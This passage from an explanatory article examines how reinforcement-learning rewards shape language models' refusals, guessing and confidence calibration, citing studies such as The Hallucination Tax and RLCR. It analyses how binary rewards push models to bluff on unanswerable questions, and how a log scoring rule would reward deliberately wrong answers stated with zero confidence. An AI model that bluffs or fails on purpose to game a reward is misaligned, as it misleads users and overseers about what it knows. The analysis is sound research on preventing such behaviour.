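| 32B, supervised on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
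| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

All the reasoning models attempted far more questions than the ordinary ones. But supervised training on worked reasoning had almost the same effect as reinforcement learning in the Qwen groups, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. Calibration got worse in the 14-billion-parameter group, barely changed in the 32-billion one and improved for DeepSeek. Part of DeepSeek's improvement comes from greater accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

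### Guessing and refusal

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p. A refusal earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

When a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, training treats refusals as errors. Suppose a model refuses a question 60% of the time, answers wrongly 30% of the time and answers correctly 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.1, so a refusal and a wrong answer both have an advantage of −0.1. The exact update lowers the refusal's logit twice as fast as the wrong answer's, because refusal is twice as common. An unanswerable question gives no direct signal, so any drop in refusals on such questions must come from training on questions the model can answer.

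Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this loss in four models. They trained each model on ordinary maths problems, then tested it on problems with missing or contradictory information, telling it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Refusals fell in every model. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

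Any answer to an unanswerable problem is wrong, so the error rate rose from 70% to 92% if the model tried to answer whenever it didn't refuse. This is one of the clearest before-and-after measurements of error amplification in language models. But these error rates may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted as refusals only responses with the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer box, and a model might have pointed out the missing information in other words.

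Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. The same model's refusal rate on the word problems rose to 85%. On factual questions with no answer, it reached 99%, compared with 9% after standard training, even though all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and didn't learn to refuse until the share was 30%.

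The remedy reduced accuracy on some ordinary problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on harder problems from a school competition. Some of these losses may be refusals of problems the model could have solved. A language model wrote the unanswerable training problems, and a manual check of a sample found about 13% were faulty, so training sometimes rewarded the model for refusing problems that had answers. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so the 99% figure does not show whether the model would still answer ordinary ones.

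Another option is to charge for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then guessing is better only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% for λ = 1, or above 75% for λ = 3. The penalty discourages bluffing but makes hard problems harder to learn. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would score higher by always refusing, and would then stop producing the rare correct answers that it needs to learn from.

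### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also keep attempting hard problems while training rewards it for stating its confidence accurately. In the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward as

R = r − (q − r)²,

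where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model reports a confidence q equal to p. A model with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.04 if it reports 20% confidence and −0.6 if it reports 100%. Since p² increases with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a proof that this holds for a class of scoring rules.

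However, the formula gives little reward for progress on hard problems. Raising the success rate from 1% to 5% adds 0.04 to the expected reward under the ordinary scheme but only 0.0024 under RLCR.

The scoring rule also matters, because some rules reward deliberate failure. Suppose the reward used the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, instead of the squared difference. A model that accurately reported a 50% chance of success would then have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. The wrong answer would earn a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success was below about 65%, which includes every hard problem.

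*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration. In its experiments, rewards designed to favour overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce that bias in the model.

Methods that improve calibration have often reduced accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods made Qwen3-8B less accurate. *Prospective Hindsight* (October 2026) instead trains a model on the gap between its predicted and actual success. It reports better performance and calibration on both single-answer tasks and a multi-turn personal-assistant task.
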